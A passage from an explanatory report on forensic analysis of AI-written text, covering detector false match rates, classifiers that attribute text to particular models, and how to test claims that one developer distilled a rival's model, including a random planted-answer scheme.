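Some disputes are about whether the named author wrote a text or had a chatbot write it. An analyst can compare the text with machine writing in general and with the author's own earlier work. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, reports simple but consistent patterns in how often models use particular n-grams, which could help with the first comparison. But people who write formulaic prose may show similar patterns, so an accusation needs to be backed by a false match rate for writers like the accused,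 not just a detector vendor's overall accuracy figure.

A result of "human" is also weak evidence, at least if the person knew how to avoid detection, because Pangram missed nearly all the fine-tuned imitations of authors. Many texts also mix human and AI writing, like the o4-mini drafts that people edited to sound like themselves. Earlier drafts, notes and a document's editing history are often better evidence, because they record how the text was written.

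### Which model wrote a text

Models have different writing habits, so identifying which model wrote a text is a kind of authorship attribution. Gupta and Ishihara, for example, trained classifiers on reviews by the six models they studied.

Such a classifier picks from a closed list, so one trained on six models will attribute a seventh model's text to one of the six or to a human. Its answer may also depend on the prompt, since a follow-up prompt alone set some of Pawłowski and Walkowiak's French stories apart. In a dispute, the analyst would need to add other models and prompts to the training data, allow the answer "none of these", and report how often the classifier attributes an unlisted model's text to a listed one.

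### Whether one model learned from another

Developers sometimes train a model on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation, which the rival's terms of use may forbid. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

Similar style is weak evidence that one developer trained its model on another's outputs. Both developers may have trained on much the same web pages, which now include a lot of chatbot-written text. A new model can therefore pick up a rival's characteristic phrases, or even its name, from ordinary websites. Style similarity also cannot show which model learned from the other or whether both learned from a third. The ideal test would compare the accused developer's model with one trained the same way but without the rival's outputs, and usually only that developer could build that second model.

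A developer could make its outputs easier to trace by planting a random pattern in them, much as *Hubble* planted texts in training data. Suppose the developer chooses 20 obscure questions, writes four equally good answers to each, and randomly picks one for its model to give every time. An unrelated model that always gave one of the four answers would match on about five questions, and on 15 or more about four times in a million. Training on the same web pages from before the choice could not explain such a result, because the choice was random.

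Even if another developer's model reproduced a chatbot's planted answers, this would show only that the answers had reached the model's training data. Users post chatbot answers on public websites, and the developer could have collected them there without using the chatbot. To show deliberate distillation, the accuser would need other evidence, such as account records showing that someone at the developer's company requested answers in bulk.
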